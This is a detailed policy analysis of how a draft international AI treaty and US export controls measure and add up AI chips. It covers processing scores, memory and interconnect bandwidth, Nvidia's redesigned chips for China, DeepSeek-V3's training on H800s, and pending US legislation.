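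The comparison exaggerates what one such chip can do. On-chip memory is small, so an owner may need to spread a large model over many LPUs. Cerebras gets around this partly by making a single processor from most of a silicon wafer. But once the model fits, these designs can generate text very quickly, and a limit on DRAM bandwidth would not cover them. Nor would it cover a chip that read its weights from fast flash memory.

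Adding SRAM bandwidth to the total would also raise the scores of ordinary chips, because every modern processor has fast caches. The size of the increase would depend on which level of cache the parties counted, and manufacturers do not always publish cache speeds. The parties could count SRAM only in chips that use it to hold a model's weights, but an inspector cannot tell which chips do so from a datasheet, because it depends on how the owner runs them. TPP at least gives a score to chips that hold weights in SRAM, because they still need arithmetic units to use those weights.

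## Interconnect bandwidth: which chips are added together

From October 2022 to October 2023, US officials used interconnect bandwidth, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, to help decide which chips to restrict. The MIRI draft instead uses links between chips to decide which chips an inspector should add together.

### Links inside and between servers

Developers can divide a training run among chips in several ways. They can give each group of chips its own copy of the model and a different share of the text, then combine the changes to the weights after every step. They can also place different layers on different chips, so that each chip passes its results to the next. In a third method, tensor parallelism, several chips split the multiplications within each layer and exchange results after each layer.

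Chips in the same server exchange data over short, fast links, such as Nvidia's NVLink, while servers communicate over a slower network. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes both for the H800, the Chinese version of the H100. Each chip's NVLink connection carries 200 gigabytes per second in each direction, and its network adapter carries 50. NVLink specifications usually add the two directions together, which gives 400 gigabytes per second for the H800. Network speeds are usually given in bits, so the adapter is rated at 400 gigabits per second.

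The table shows how long each link would take, at full speed, to send 16 gigabytes, the size of a model with 8 billion 16-bit weights.

| Link | Speed in one direction | Time for one transfer | Time for 100,000 transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, inside a server | 450 GB/s | 0.04 seconds | 1 hour |
| H800, inside a server | 200 GB/s | 0.08 seconds | 2 hours |
| 400 Gbit/s adapter, between servers | 50 GB/s | 0.3 seconds | 9 hours |
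| 25 Gbit/s network link | 3.1 GB/s | 5 seconds | 6 days |
| 1 Gbit/s internet connection | 0.125 GB/s | 2 minutes | 5 months |

### The October 2022 rule

In its first rule on AI chips, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) required a licence for exports to China only if a chip had both:

- a processing score of 4,800 or more, on an early version of TPP; and
- a total transfer rate of 600 gigabytes per second or more to and from other chips, not counting memory such as DRAM.

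A manufacturer could therefore keep a chip outside the rule by lowering either figure. The same document put much lighter controls, aimed at countries such as Iran and North Korea, on slower chips. Those controls applied to any chip that reached either a modest processing speed or a transfer rate of 150 gigabytes per second.

Nvidia chose to lower the transfer rate. Lee (2022), in *Exclusive-Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets U.S. export controls*, reported that the A800 had a rate of 400 gigabytes per second, down from 600 for the A100. According to HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports*, the other main specifications were virtually unchanged. The rule also covered chips programmable to reach 600, but Nvidia told Lee that the A800 could not be programmed to do so.

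The A100's processing score is only about 4% above 4,800, so Nvidia could have slowed its arithmetic slightly instead. A slight slowdown would not have been enough for the H100, which would have had to lose 70% of its arithmetic speed. For the H800, Nvidia again cut the speed of the links, from 900 gigabytes per second to 400, according to a specification sheet described in the Taipei Times (2023). It also slowed the chip's 64-bit arithmetic, which AI developers hardly use.

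The Chinese company Biren reportedly made a much smaller change. SemiAnalysis' *How China’s Biren Is Attempting To Evade US Sanctions* explains that Biren's BR100 chip had eight links of 64 gigabytes per second each and another connection of 128, for a total of 640. Biren removed one link, which brought the total to 576, 4% below the limit.

| Chip | Processing score | Transfer rate (GB/s) | Restricted in October 2022? | Restricted in October 2023? |
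|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | about 4,990 | 600 | yes | yes |
| A800 | about 4,990 | 400 | no | yes |
| H100 | 15,840 | 900 | yes | yes |
| H800 | 15,840 | 400 | no | yes |
| BR100, original | about 16,400 | 640 | yes | yes |
| BR100, revised | about 16,400 | 576 | disputed | yes |

The BR100's processing score uses Biren's own figures, and SemiAnalysis notes that the company counted operations differently from US officials.

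SemiAnalysis doubted that the revised chip escaped the rule. The US government had no way to check that Biren had disabled the eighth link. The BR100 also consists of two dies, joined inside the package by a connection of 896 gigabytes per second. The rule did not specify whether the limit applied to a die or to a finished package, and each die would exceed the limit if this connection counted. The Star's *Chinese chip startup shows key gap in Biden export curbs* (2022) reported that Biren believed it could keep using its Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC. But Jon Peddie Research reported that TSMC had suspended production while it worked out whether the chips were restricted.

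### Why officials dropped the measure

The slower links seem to have been a fairly small handicap for Nvidia's customers. Naveen Rao, who ran a company that helped developers train models on limited hardware, told Reuters that he expected the H800 to slow systems by 10 to 30%. He thought that, for perhaps ten years, developers could get around the limit with better algorithms. But Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, predicted that the gap between Chinese and US hardware would grow quickly as training runs became larger. Both men made their forecasts before Nvidia had shipped the H800 in large numbers.

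A buyer could also make up for slower chips by spending more. One person in the industry told Reuters that if a training run took twice as long, it might cost $20 million instead of $10 million, which would not stop a company such as Alibaba or Baidu.

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security removed interconnect bandwidth from its criteria, citing public comments, recent technology and its analysis of the first rule's effect on national security. The 4,800 cut-off now applied regardless of a chip's link speed, so the A800 and H800 lost their exemption. Officials brought back a limit on links in April 2025, but as one of several alternative criteria, so slower links alone still did not exempt a chip.

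### How DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s

The best evidence of what the H800 could do came more than a year after the agency dropped the measure. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. Training took 2.788 million chip-hours, which would cost about $5.6 million at $2 per chip-hour, excluding earlier research and trial runs. Pre-training accounted for 2.664 million of those chip-hours and lasted less than two months. DeepSeek reported that V3 performed about as well as the leading closed models of the time.

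DeepSeek designed V3 and its software around the hardware. The model contains many small sub-networks called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. DeepSeek spread 256 experts over 64 chips in eight servers, so the chips constantly had to send tokens to one another. Without further changes, communication would have taken about as long as the arithmetic.

Engineers hid most of this delay by having each chip compute on one batch of data while it exchanged another. They also limited each token to experts in at most four servers. A chip sent the token once to each of those servers, where NVLink passed it on to the right chips. According to Zhao and colleagues, DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism during training because it was inefficient over the H800's slower NVLink. But these methods used up to 20 of the processing blocks on each chip for communication instead of the model's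 arithmetic.

The US limit slowed the links among the eight chips in each DeepSeek server but had little effect on the network that joined 256 servers into one machine. Each 400-gigabit adapter in that network carries 100 gigabytes per second in both directions combined, far below the limit of 600. DeepSeek gave every server eight of these adapters, one per chip, partly to make up for the slower NVLink.

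DeepSeek did not publish a comparison with the same model trained on H100s, so the effect of the slower links on training speed is unknown. One can estimate how much of their peak speed the chips reached. Zhao and colleagues give about 250 billion operations per token, and DeepSeek trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, for a total of 3.7 × 10^24 operations. Dividing by the pre-training time gives about 390 trillion operations a second per chip, which is 39% of the H800's peak on 16-bit numbers, or about 20% of its peak on 8-bit numbers. MIRI's drafters assume 50% of the 8-bit peak when estimating training time. Slow links may explain part of the difference, but DeepSeek also kept some of the arithmetic in longer formats, which are slower.

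V3 is therefore good evidence that a capable developer can train a leading model on chips with reduced links, but links still matter a great deal when a model of this type generates text, because its experts sit on different chips. Zhao and colleagues calculate that a system with 400-gigabit adapters could generate at most 67 tokens a second for each user. With links of 900 gigabytes per second in each direction, as in Nvidia's GB200 rack, the limit would be about 1,200. Both figures are theoretical and assume perfect use of the links.

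The number of chips may have constrained DeepSeek more than their links did. Its network design could connect up to 16,384 chips, but the company installed just over 2,000, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to "policy and regulatory constraints". Under the MIRI draft, each H800 would count as one H100-equivalent despite its slower links. If Rao's estimate is right, this count only modestly overstates the chip's value for training.

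### How the MIRI draft defines a cluster

In the MIRI draft, links help decide which chips inspectors add up and compare with the limit of 16 H100-equivalents. Under the definition by Scher and colleagues, chips form a networked cluster if they meet any one of three tests:

- they are physically co-located;
- the total bandwidth between separate servers or other chassis is more than 25 gigabits per second; or
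- their owner has networked them to perform workloads together.

The drafters chose 25 gigabits per second because it is faster than internet connections outside data centres, so ordinary people should not exceed it by accident. They also wanted to make it difficult to train one model across several sets of chips that are each below the limit. A single adapter in DeepSeek's servers is 16 times as fast.

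The draft's wording needs some work because it covers "any set of AI chips or networked cluster" above the limit, and a "set", read literally, could include chips scattered across a whole country. The commentary describes clusters as interconnected chips, so the three tests are presumably meant to determine which chips should be counted together.

The draft lists three servers in one building, each with eight H100s, as an example of a covered cluster. If three laboratories in a university building each owned one of these servers, the state would have to declare them and place them under monitoring, even if they were in different rooms and had no connection to one another. Two servers would be exactly at the limit, and adding a powerful gaming card anywhere in the building would exceed it.

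It makes sense to count the three servers together, because staff could connect them with cables in an afternoon. An inspector who looked only at the existing links would learn only how the servers were connected on the day of the visit. But the laboratories may not know what the others own, so someone would have to keep a total for each building. The university couldn't escape the rule by moving one server across the campus, because Article V forbids splitting up a cluster for that purpose. If the third server had been in another building from the start, whether to count it with the other two would depend on how far "co-located" extends and on the speed of the campus network.

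The same test gives an odd result for a large block of flats where 40 residents each own an RTX 5090 gaming card. Together the cards come to about 17 H100-equivalents in one building. They might also fail the bandwidth test, since 40 home connections of 1 gigabit per second add up to 40 gigabits per second. The drafters wanted to leave hobbyists alone, so they probably did not intend either result.

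Counting only chips with the same owner would solve this problem but create a worse one. A commercial data centre might rent space to 30 customers, each with one server of eight H100s. No customer would exceed the limit, yet the building would hold 240 H100s that someone could quickly connect. A state could also divide a large cluster among companies it controlled. An exemption for consumer cards in private homes would be safer, provided nobody used them together.

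The bandwidth test matters most when chips are far apart. Suppose a company has 16 H100s in each of two cities, connected by a 10-gigabit line. The chips are not co-located and the line does not exceed the bandwidth limit, so they form one cluster only if the company uses them together. Training a single model across both sites would count as using them together, but copying backup files presumably would not. An inspector could not tell these uses apart by examining the hardware and would need records of what the chips were doing. If the company upgraded to a 100-gigabit line for its backups, all 32 chips would become a covered cluster even if they never worked on the same task.

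Developers have become better at training over slower links, as the work by Zhao and colleagues illustrates, so the parties may need to lower the bandwidth limit over time. They should also specify how to calculate bandwidth. The draft limit applies to the total bandwidth between separate chassis, which could mean the rated speed of every port, the speed of the connections in use or the traffic that passes through them. Three servers with one 10-gigabit port each would exceed the limit if inspectors added up the port speeds, although no server could send data faster than 10 gigabits per second. Rated port speed is the easiest of these to check, because an inspector can read it from the equipment and the owner cannot lower it by changing a software setting just before a visit.

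## Cut-offs and running totals: does adding up performance prevent redesign?

The MIRI draft adds up the chips in a building or on a fast network, while US export officials have mostly judged chips one at a time. This difference supports an argument that a treaty would avoid the redesigns that weakened the export controls. It has three premises:

1. Manufacturers redesigned chips because officials compared each chip with a cut-off, however many chips a buyer had.
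2. A consolidation treaty can add up all the chips at a site or in a country.
3. In a total, a chip at 99% of a cut-off counts 99% as much as a chip at the cut-off, so a designer gains very little by going just under it.

Each premise is partly true, but a treaty that adds up chips still needs some cut-offs, and the total is unreliable if the unit is poorly chosen.

### What a designer gains

Nvidia's redesigned chips are good evidence that cut-offs caused the redesigns. Six of the chips it made for China came within 4% of a limit. Customers had no reason to want a chip slowed by that particular amount, but the last 1% of performance determined how freely Nvidia could sell it.

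A limit on total performance removes most of this reward. Under the MIRI draft, an owner could keep outside a declared facility either 47 RTX 4090 gaming cards or 53 RTX 4090Ds, the slower redesign that kept Nvidia's top gaming card on sale in China. The 4090D did about 10% less AI work in tests, so 53 of them would do the work of about 48 RTX 4090s, a gain of about one card.

This works because the card's AI performance fell in step with its TPP. For any redesign, one can calculate how much more work an owner gets from the same total:

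gain = share of usefulness kept ÷ share of score kept

A gain of 1 means the redesign makes no difference. The table applies the formula to four real chips and one hypothetical one, using TPP as the score. The usefulness figures come from benchmarks for the RTX 4090D, an industry forecast for the H800, and memory bandwidth for text generation on the H20 and L20.

| Redesigned chip | Compared with | Work | Score kept | Usefulness kept | Gain |
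|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H800 | H100 | training | 100% | 70–90% | 0.7–0.9 |
| RTX 4090D | RTX 4090 | AI benchmarks | 89% | 90% | 1.0 |
| H20 | H100 | pre-training | 15% | 15% | 1.0 |
| B300 without its extra 4-bit speed | B300 | 8-bit training | 67% | 100% | 1.5 |
| L20 | H100 | text generation, small batches | 12% | 26% | 2.1 |
| H20 | H100 | text generation, small batches | 15% | 119% | 8.0 |

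Nobody limited by total TPP would choose an H800 over an H100, because it uses the same allowance and trains more slowly. For the same total TPP, H20s are no better than H100s for pre-training, but they generate eight times as much text. Adding up TPP does not prevent this, because TPP leaves out the memory bandwidth that makes the H20 useful.

A total can even encourage redesigns that a cut-off would not. Under a cut-off, a designer has no reason to keep reducing a chip's score once it is below the limit. Under a total, every reduction that doesn't affect the owner's work lets the owner hold more chips. If Nvidia sold a B300 with the 4-bit speed of a B200, customers who train on 8-bit numbers would lose nothing and could own 50% more chips.

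### Totals in US export policy

US officials have also tried to limit totals. The Commerce Department issued BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) a week before President Biden left office. It gave most countries an allocation of 790 million TPP each for 2025 to 2027. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) presented the same limit as 50,000 advanced chips. Eighteen close allies had no limit, and China and other countries under US arms embargoes had no allocation. Officials would normally approve licences until a country reached its allocation, then refuse them. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* included a dashboard to show how much of its allocation each country had used.

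The rule set limits on totals of several sizes:

| Total | TPP | In H100s | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shipment under the small-order exemption | 3.2 million | 202 | exporter must notify officials first |
| One buyer's small orders in a year | 26.9 million | 1,698 | buyer needs a licence for more |
| One buyer in a closely allied country | 253 million | 15,972 | exporter must send officials the buyer's written assurances |
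| One country, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 49,874 | officials refuse further licences |
| One country with a US government agreement | 1,580 million | 99,747 | officials refuse further licences |

To account for buyers who might split their orders, the rule counted everything that a buyer's ultimate parent company received from all exporters in a calendar year towards the small-order exemption, so a company could not get a second allowance by creating a subsidiary or changing supplier. According to *New BIS License Type C75* (2025), a government notice to exporters, the exemption covers quantities well below what a developer needs to train the most advanced models.

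The country totals were much less complete. Small orders did not count towards them, so ten unrelated companies that each bought the small-order maximum for three years would receive 807 million TPP, more than the country's whole allocation. Approved data-centre operators had separate allocations, which could reach the equivalent of 320,000 advanced chips over two years. BIS described the country allocation as a limit on the installed base, but did not count any chips exported before 2025.

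Officials also counted only chips above the cut-off for a full licence, and the H20 is below it. A country could have imported 500,000 H20s, with the combined TPP of about 75,000 H100s, without using any of its allocation. Once a country had used up its allocation, a manufacturer would have had a strong reason to design a chip below the cut-off, as it did under the earlier rules.

Nobody found out whether manufacturers would have done this. The law firm Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* reports that the agency began withdrawing the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before it was due to take effect.

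The Bureau of Industry and Security used a different kind of total in its January 2026 rule on sales to China. To get case-by-case review, an exporter must show that the total TPP of a product sent to China and Macau will be at most 50% of the total TPP of that product shipped to customers in the United States since its launch there. Every unit of a product has the same TPP, so the rule in effect limits the number of chips. A company that has sold a million of a given chip in the United States can send up to 500,000 to China and Macau.

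The condition is simple, but it discourages redesign. Officials identify a product by its TPP, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, peak power and the amount of memory in its package. A version cut down for China would differ in at least one of these and would have no US sales, so its allowance would apparently be zero. But the condition does not limit China's total capacity, because it does not count Chinese-made chips or anything China already has.

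One proposal in Congress would have limited that capacity directly. In August 2025 John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025), warned the Commerce Secretary of "death by a thousand sub-threshold chips". He argued that the previous administration had focused too much on particular kinds of chips and too little on the total. He wanted to allow sales only of chips slightly better than the best China could mass-produce, and to hold China's total computing power, including that of chips it makes itself, to 10% of the US total.

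Moolenaar listed four measures for judging single chips, but he did not name a unit for the total. Whether China was over the limit could depend on the unit. China's H20s, for example, count for eight times as much by memory bandwidth as by TPP.

A country's total also misses chips that its companies rent abroad. Morrison Foerster reports that the November 2026 rule requires licences for chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies based in China. This is a smaller problem for consolidation, because inspectors would monitor a declared facility whoever used it remotely. It would matter more if a treaty also capped each country's capacity.

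### Cut-offs in the MIRI draft

The draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents is a cut-off on a total, and a manufacturer could design a product to fit under it. A server with eight B200s counts as 18.2 H100-equivalents, so it must be in a declared facility. If Nvidia slowed each chip by about 12%, the server would count as 16 and could stay outside. MIRI's later limit on high-bandwidth memory would also restrict the server to 160 gigabytes per chip. Many small laboratories would probably accept a slightly slower server to avoid inspections or moving their hardware.

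Redesigning a server to fit under the draft's limit would do much less harm than redesigning a chip to fit under an export cut-off. A buyer can order any number of chips that are each just below the export cut-off, but the server's owner still has only 16 units in one place, which is the amount the drafters were willing to leave unmonitored.

However, the draft does not limit how many such sets a country may have. Sixty-three separate sets of 16 H100s would contain 1,008 chips, none of which would have to appear in the country's register. At half their peak 8-bit speed, these chips together could exceed the draft's limit of 10^24 operations per training run in just under twelve days, though slow links between the sites would probably slow the run. Using them together would break the agreement, but inspectors would have no list of places to check. A national total that included small sets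 would at least show that a country had an unusual number of them.

Scher and colleagues also set a cut-off for sales in the draft, asking states to monitor only those above one H100-equivalent. A single H100 counts as exactly one, so its sale is not above the limit. Someone could buy 17 H100s one at a time and end up with a cluster that needs monitoring, without making a purchase that states had to monitor.

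It is also unclear whether the cut-off applies to each chip or to the whole order. If it applies to each chip, a manufacturer could sell any number of chips that each count as 0.99 units. If it applies to the order, a buyer could place 18 orders for six H20s each. Each order would count as 0.9 units, but the 108 chips together would exceed 16 units.

States could fix both problems by keeping a running total for each buyer, as US officials planned to do for small orders. The draft allows for this, since Article V has states monitor the "aggregation" of chips as well as their sale, but it does not specify how. This would require more record-keeping on ordinary customers, including people who buy gaming cards.

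The agreement also treats AI chips differently from other advanced chips. Under Article VI, its technical body tracks sales of AI chips between member states but does not restrict sales of other advanced chips between them. A manufacturer could therefore try to design a chip that was useful for AI but did not fit the definition of an AI chip. This would not help it sell to states outside the agreement, because those sales need authorisation for both kinds of chip.

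Article VI also allows the executive council to limit how many AI chips factories produce each year, but does not give a unit. A limit on the number of chips would encourage manufacturers to make each one as powerful as possible. A limit on total TPP would avoid that, though it would still favour chips like the H20.

### The smallest chip worth counting

A national total also needs a minimum performance per chip, because almost every computer can do some AI work. Even if an ordinary PC counted as a hundredth of an H100, 100 million of them would add up to 1 million H100-equivalents. A 10% error in counting them could hide a data centre with 100,000 H100s.

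But any minimum is another cut-off, and a chip just below it isn't counted. With a minimum of 1,600 TPP, a state could hide the equivalent of 1,000 H100s in about 10,000 chips. With a minimum of 160 TPP, it would need about 100,000. Each chip needs its own package, space on a circuit board and a connection to the others, so a lower minimum makes this kind of evasion more expensive, but it also means counting more of the chips in ordinary electronics.

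The parties could instead decide what to count by location. They could leave out computers in normal household and office use, but count every processor, however small, in a data centre. The MIRI draft already does something similar within a cluster, where it adds up the capacity of all chips that can train or run AI. Someone could still spread chips across many homes and offices, but would then have to make them work together over slow connections.

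### Sellers and states

Nvidia redesigned its chips to keep its Chinese customers. It needed products that were legal to sell, good enough to attract buyers and cheap enough to sell at a profit. It also had to tell buyers what the chips could do, so analysts could work out how each one fitted under the limits.

Under a treaty, a state that wanted to hide capacity from other states would probably start with unregistered chips, such as smuggled ones, rather than redesigned ones. An H20 still counts as 15% of an H100, while an unregistered chip isn't counted at all. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Adding up declared chips does not help find chips like these.

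Redesign would appeal more to a state that wanted an advantage without breaking the agreement. A hidden data centre is an obvious violation if inspectors find it, but if they find a declared facility full of chips that perform much better than their score suggests, the state can say that it followed the rules. Such a state would also have fewer commercial constraints than Nvidia. It could pay for oversized or inefficient chips that no company would buy, and it would not need to publish their specifications.

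Chip makers would have their own reason to look for gaps, because monitoring burdens customers and a manufacturer could charge more for a server that narrowly avoids it. Of the treaty's incentives, this is the most like Nvidia's under the export controls. The products would probably be as easy to spot as Nvidia's, because the manufacturer would have to advertise them.

Monitoring factories would make redesign harder for both states and companies. Under the MIRI draft, monitors would follow AI chips from the manufacture of the processor and memory through testing, packaging and assembly. Scher and colleagues note that one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and that two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory. Monitors could therefore see a new design well before any customer received it. China's growing chip industry would make this harder, since monitors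 would need access to its factories too.

The draft also restricts research on "more performant or more efficient AI chips", which the export controls do not. It is unclear whether this would cover a chip like the H20, which has faster memory than the H100 but much slower arithmetic. If the restriction applied only to arithmetic speed, a designer could improve everything else.

The slow US response to redesigned chips is a more worrying precedent. Officials took about a year to close the gap the A800 used, and they did not restrict the H20 until 17 months after analysts described it. The limits of April 2025 did not cover the L20 because its memory bandwidth was too low.

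With a running total, a delay like this would do less damage. Each H20 would have used up part of its owner's allowance from the first day, even if the count was too low. But correcting the count might take longer under a treaty. BIS could change its rules without China's consent. The draft treaty's technical body can propose changes to technical definitions through its director-general, but the United States and China can each veto them, so either could keep open a gap that benefited it.

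The parties could reduce this problem by forbidding delivery of any new design until both sides have agreed how much it counts. A veto would then keep the chip in the factory instead of letting its owner use it at too low a score. Similarly, under the 50% condition, a new chip has no allowance until the manufacturer has sold it in the United States.

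## Combining measures in one rule

The H20 counts for too little under the MIRI draft because the draft's main unit measures only arithmetic. Memory bandwidth alone would have gaps of its own, so several US rules and bills use more than one measure. There are five main ways to combine them:

| Method | How it treats a chip | How a designer can get around it | US example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any limit | covers it if it reaches at least one limit | keep every measure below its limit | limits of April 2025 |
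| All limits | covers it only if it reaches every limit | lower one measure | rule of October 2022 |
| Weighted formula | combines the measures into one score | lower the measure that customers need least | limit on memory plus interconnect bandwidth, April 2025 |
| Strongest measure | scores it on whichever measure rates it highest | lower that measure | TPP, which uses a chip's best number format |
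| List | covers it if the list names or closely describes it | make a different model | tariff of January 2026 |

One rule can combine these methods. The October 2023 rule covers a chip that meets any of several tests, some of which require both a certain TPP and a certain density.

### "And" in a restriction and in an exemption

The October 2022 rule restricted only chips that reached both of its limits, so Nvidia could free the A100 by slowing its links alone.

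The January 2026 rule on sales to China also joins two limits with "and", but with the opposite effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security reviews applications case by case if a chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its total DRAM bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. It reviews applications for other chips with a presumption of denial. Because the two limits define an exception, a chip that reaches either one loses the easier review.

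Suppose Nvidia built a chip with the H20's TPP of 2,368 and a memory bandwidth of 8,000 gigabytes per second. Its TPP would be far below the January limit, but its memory bandwidth would disqualify it. If officials had restricted only chips that reached both limits, this chip would be exempt. A treaty that exempts weak chips should likewise require them to be weak on every measure.

### Limits drawn around two products

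Officials chose the chips before they published the limits. President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that the United States would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X to China in exchange for a 25% fee, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). Five weeks later, the Bureau of Industry and Security published its two limits and named the same two chips as examples.

A tariff that took effect on the same day, 15 January, shows how closely the limits fit. The proclamation, in the Federal Register's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), puts a 25% duty on imported chips in either of two bands:

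| TPP | Total DRAM bandwidth (GB/s) | Chip in the band |
|---|---|---|
| 14,000 to 17,500 | 4,500 to 5,000 | H200 |
| 20,800 to 21,100 | 5,800 to 6,200 | MI325X |

The proclamation doesn't name the chips, but according to Pillsbury a White House fact sheet gave both as examples. The H200, with a TPP of 15,840 and a bandwidth of 4,800, fits the first band, so the MI325X must be in the second. Its TPP is therefore above 20,800 and less than 1% below the export limit of 21,000. Its bandwidth is 5 to 11% below the bandwidth limit. Officials fitted these limits to existing chips, after years in which Nvidia had designed its chips to fit the limits.

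The tariff applies to a chip only if its TPP and memory bandwidth both fall within the same band. The H100 has the same TPP as the H200 but is exempt because its memory is slower, and the B200 is exempt because its TPP is too high. These exemptions would make no sense in a security control, but the tariff seems to have another purpose. It also exempts chips for US data centres and most other domestic uses, and Pillsbury concludes that in practice it seems to fall on chips passing through the United States on their way to China. Factories abroad make nearly all of these chips, but the easier review applies only to exports from US soil, so the chips have to enter the country first.

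The bands work like a list that describes products instead of naming them. Renaming a chip would not take it out of its band, but even a small improvement could. An H200 with 5% faster memory would have a bandwidth of 5,040 gigabytes per second, which is between the first and second bands, so it would escape the tariff and still be under both export limits. Nvidia probably could not exploit this, because the export rule offers the easier review only for products already on sale in the United States when the rule appeared.

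An upper limit also affects how officials should add up processors. The tariff counts TPP per integrated circuit, while the export formula can count it across a whole circuit board. If the tariff also counted whole boards, a board with eight H200s would have a TPP of 126,720, which is above the tariff's upper limit, so it would be exempt.

### Limits in bills before Congress

In September 2025 Senators Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren proposed the GAIN AI Act as an amendment to the annual defence bill. It would have given US customers the first chance to buy advanced chips before companies sold them to China. According to the text in the Congressional Record's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), a chip is advanced if it has any of the following:

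- a TPP of 2,400 or more and a density of 1.6 or more;
- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density of 3.2 or more; or
- a bandwidth that reaches one of the limits of April 2025 (1,400 gigabytes per second for DRAM, 1,100 for interconnect, or 1,700 for their sum).

Without the limit on the sum, a designer could build a chip just under both of the other limits, with a total bandwidth of almost 2,500 gigabytes per second. Because of the limit on the sum, a chip with a memory bandwidth of 1,399 gigabytes per second can have a link bandwidth of only about 300 gigabytes per second.

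Neither of the arithmetic tests in this bill used TPP alone, which left a gap. A chip with a TPP of 5,000 and 3,200 square millimetres of logic has a density of 1.56, so it would have fallen outside both tests, although it needs a full licence under the October 2023 rule. The definition also had no exemption for gaming, so on its face it covered cards such as the RTX 4090D.

The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), a bill that Banks, Warren and four other senators introduced in April 2026, corrects both points. It adds a limit of 4,800 on TPP alone, and it leaves out CPUs and any chip not designed or marketed for data centres. It also covers products that are "functionally equivalent or substantially similar" to those on the existing control list, so a designer could no longer be sure of avoiding control by keeping a chip below every limit. The L20 is below them all, but officials might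 decide that it is similar enough to be covered. In a treaty, the parties would have to agree on who makes that judgement.

The bill defines a further class of "restricted" chips, which have a TPP of at least 21,000, or a density of at least 21 with a TPP of at least 1,600. A chip first marketed after 1 January 2026 is also restricted if it reaches any of the much lower limits on TPP and density. This date test discourages redesign, because a new chip with a TPP just under 21,000 would still be restricted. But it treats some weak chips more strictly than strong ones. A new chip with a TPP of 5,000 would be restricted, while the older H200, with a TPP of 15,840 and a density of 19.4, would not.

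The version of the bill introduced in April only partly codifies the controls in the January rule, although the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026) describes the bill as codifying them. Its restricted class has the rule's TPP limit of 21,000 but no limit on memory bandwidth.

Fixing the numbers by law would also make them slow to change. The Commerce Department would first have to send Congress a strategy on AI competition with China, and the Bureau of Industry and Security could not revise the limits until 24 months after that, which is longer than the A800's gap stayed open. The bureau would then need a majority vote of an interagency committee and at least 30 days of consultation with Congress.

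A House committee approved its own version in January 2026, according to Pillsbury. In June the House Rules Committee (2026) published a proposed amendment with the same limits on TPP and density. Banks then got his bill into the Senate's 2027 defence bill, as WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reported in July. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill by mid-October.

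### Several measures to select chips, one to add them up

The Bureau of Industry and Security has issued further export policy since January. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau* (2026) describes the bureau's guidance of 31 May. That guidance addresses which buyers need a licence but does not settle which chips count.

The November rule on remote access offers more to treaty drafters because officials first use the existing tests on TPP and density to decide which chips count, then add up the TPP of those chips. Morrison Foerster reports that the rule applies when companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country have access to more than 12 million TPP at one data centre or across several linked ones. That is the capacity of about 757 H100s or 333 B200s.

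This keeps the total simple, but a chip that fails the first step is not counted in the total. In April 2025 the Institute for Progress wrote that the H20 fell under a different entry in the control list from the one that defines restricted AI chips. If that is still true, a data centre could rent any number of H20s to Chinese companies without getting closer to the threshold, although 5,068 of them would exceed 12 million TPP.

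Officials can also presume that doubtful chips count. Factories must treat certain advanced logic chips from designers without US approval as restricted data-centre chips unless someone shows otherwise. The November rule narrows the ways to rebut that presumption. A treaty could apply the same presumption to new designs, requiring the designer to prove that a chip was harmless.

### A limit on bandwidth or a ban on a component

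The Institute for Progress's two proposals for covering the H20 suit different purposes. A limit on memory bandwidth is easy to adjust, but designers can keep a chip's bandwidth under it, as Nvidia did with the RTX Pro 6000D.

The other proposal would cover any data-centre chip packaged with high-bandwidth memory. It relies on the controls that BIS introduced in December 2024 on high-bandwidth memory as a separate item. A designer couldn't avoid this rule by lowering a figure by 1%, and would have to use another kind of memory.

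The component test treats a chip with one small memory stack the same as a chip with eight, so it cannot measure a stock of chips. In a treaty, it would be most useful at the factory, where monitors need a yes-or-no answer and can see whether a package contains this memory without knowing how fast the chip is.

### An illustration: counting each chip by its strongest measure

A treaty could also build memory into the unit itself. The following rule is an illustration, not a proposal from any government or research group. It counts each chip by whichever measure rates it higher relative to an H100:

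count = the larger of (TPP ÷ 15,840) and (memory bandwidth in TB/s ÷ 3.35)

The table applies it to the H20 and four other chips. The figures for the MI325X come from the middle of its tariff band.

| Chip | By TPP | By memory bandwidth | Count | Chips within 16 by TPP alone | Chips within 16 by this rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 0.15 | 1.19 | 1.19 | 107 | 13 |
| L20 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 132 | 62 |
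| H200 | 1.00 | 1.43 | 1.43 | 16 | 11 |
| MI325X | 1.3 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 12 | 8 or 9 |
| B300, GB300 rack | 3.8 | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4 | 4 |

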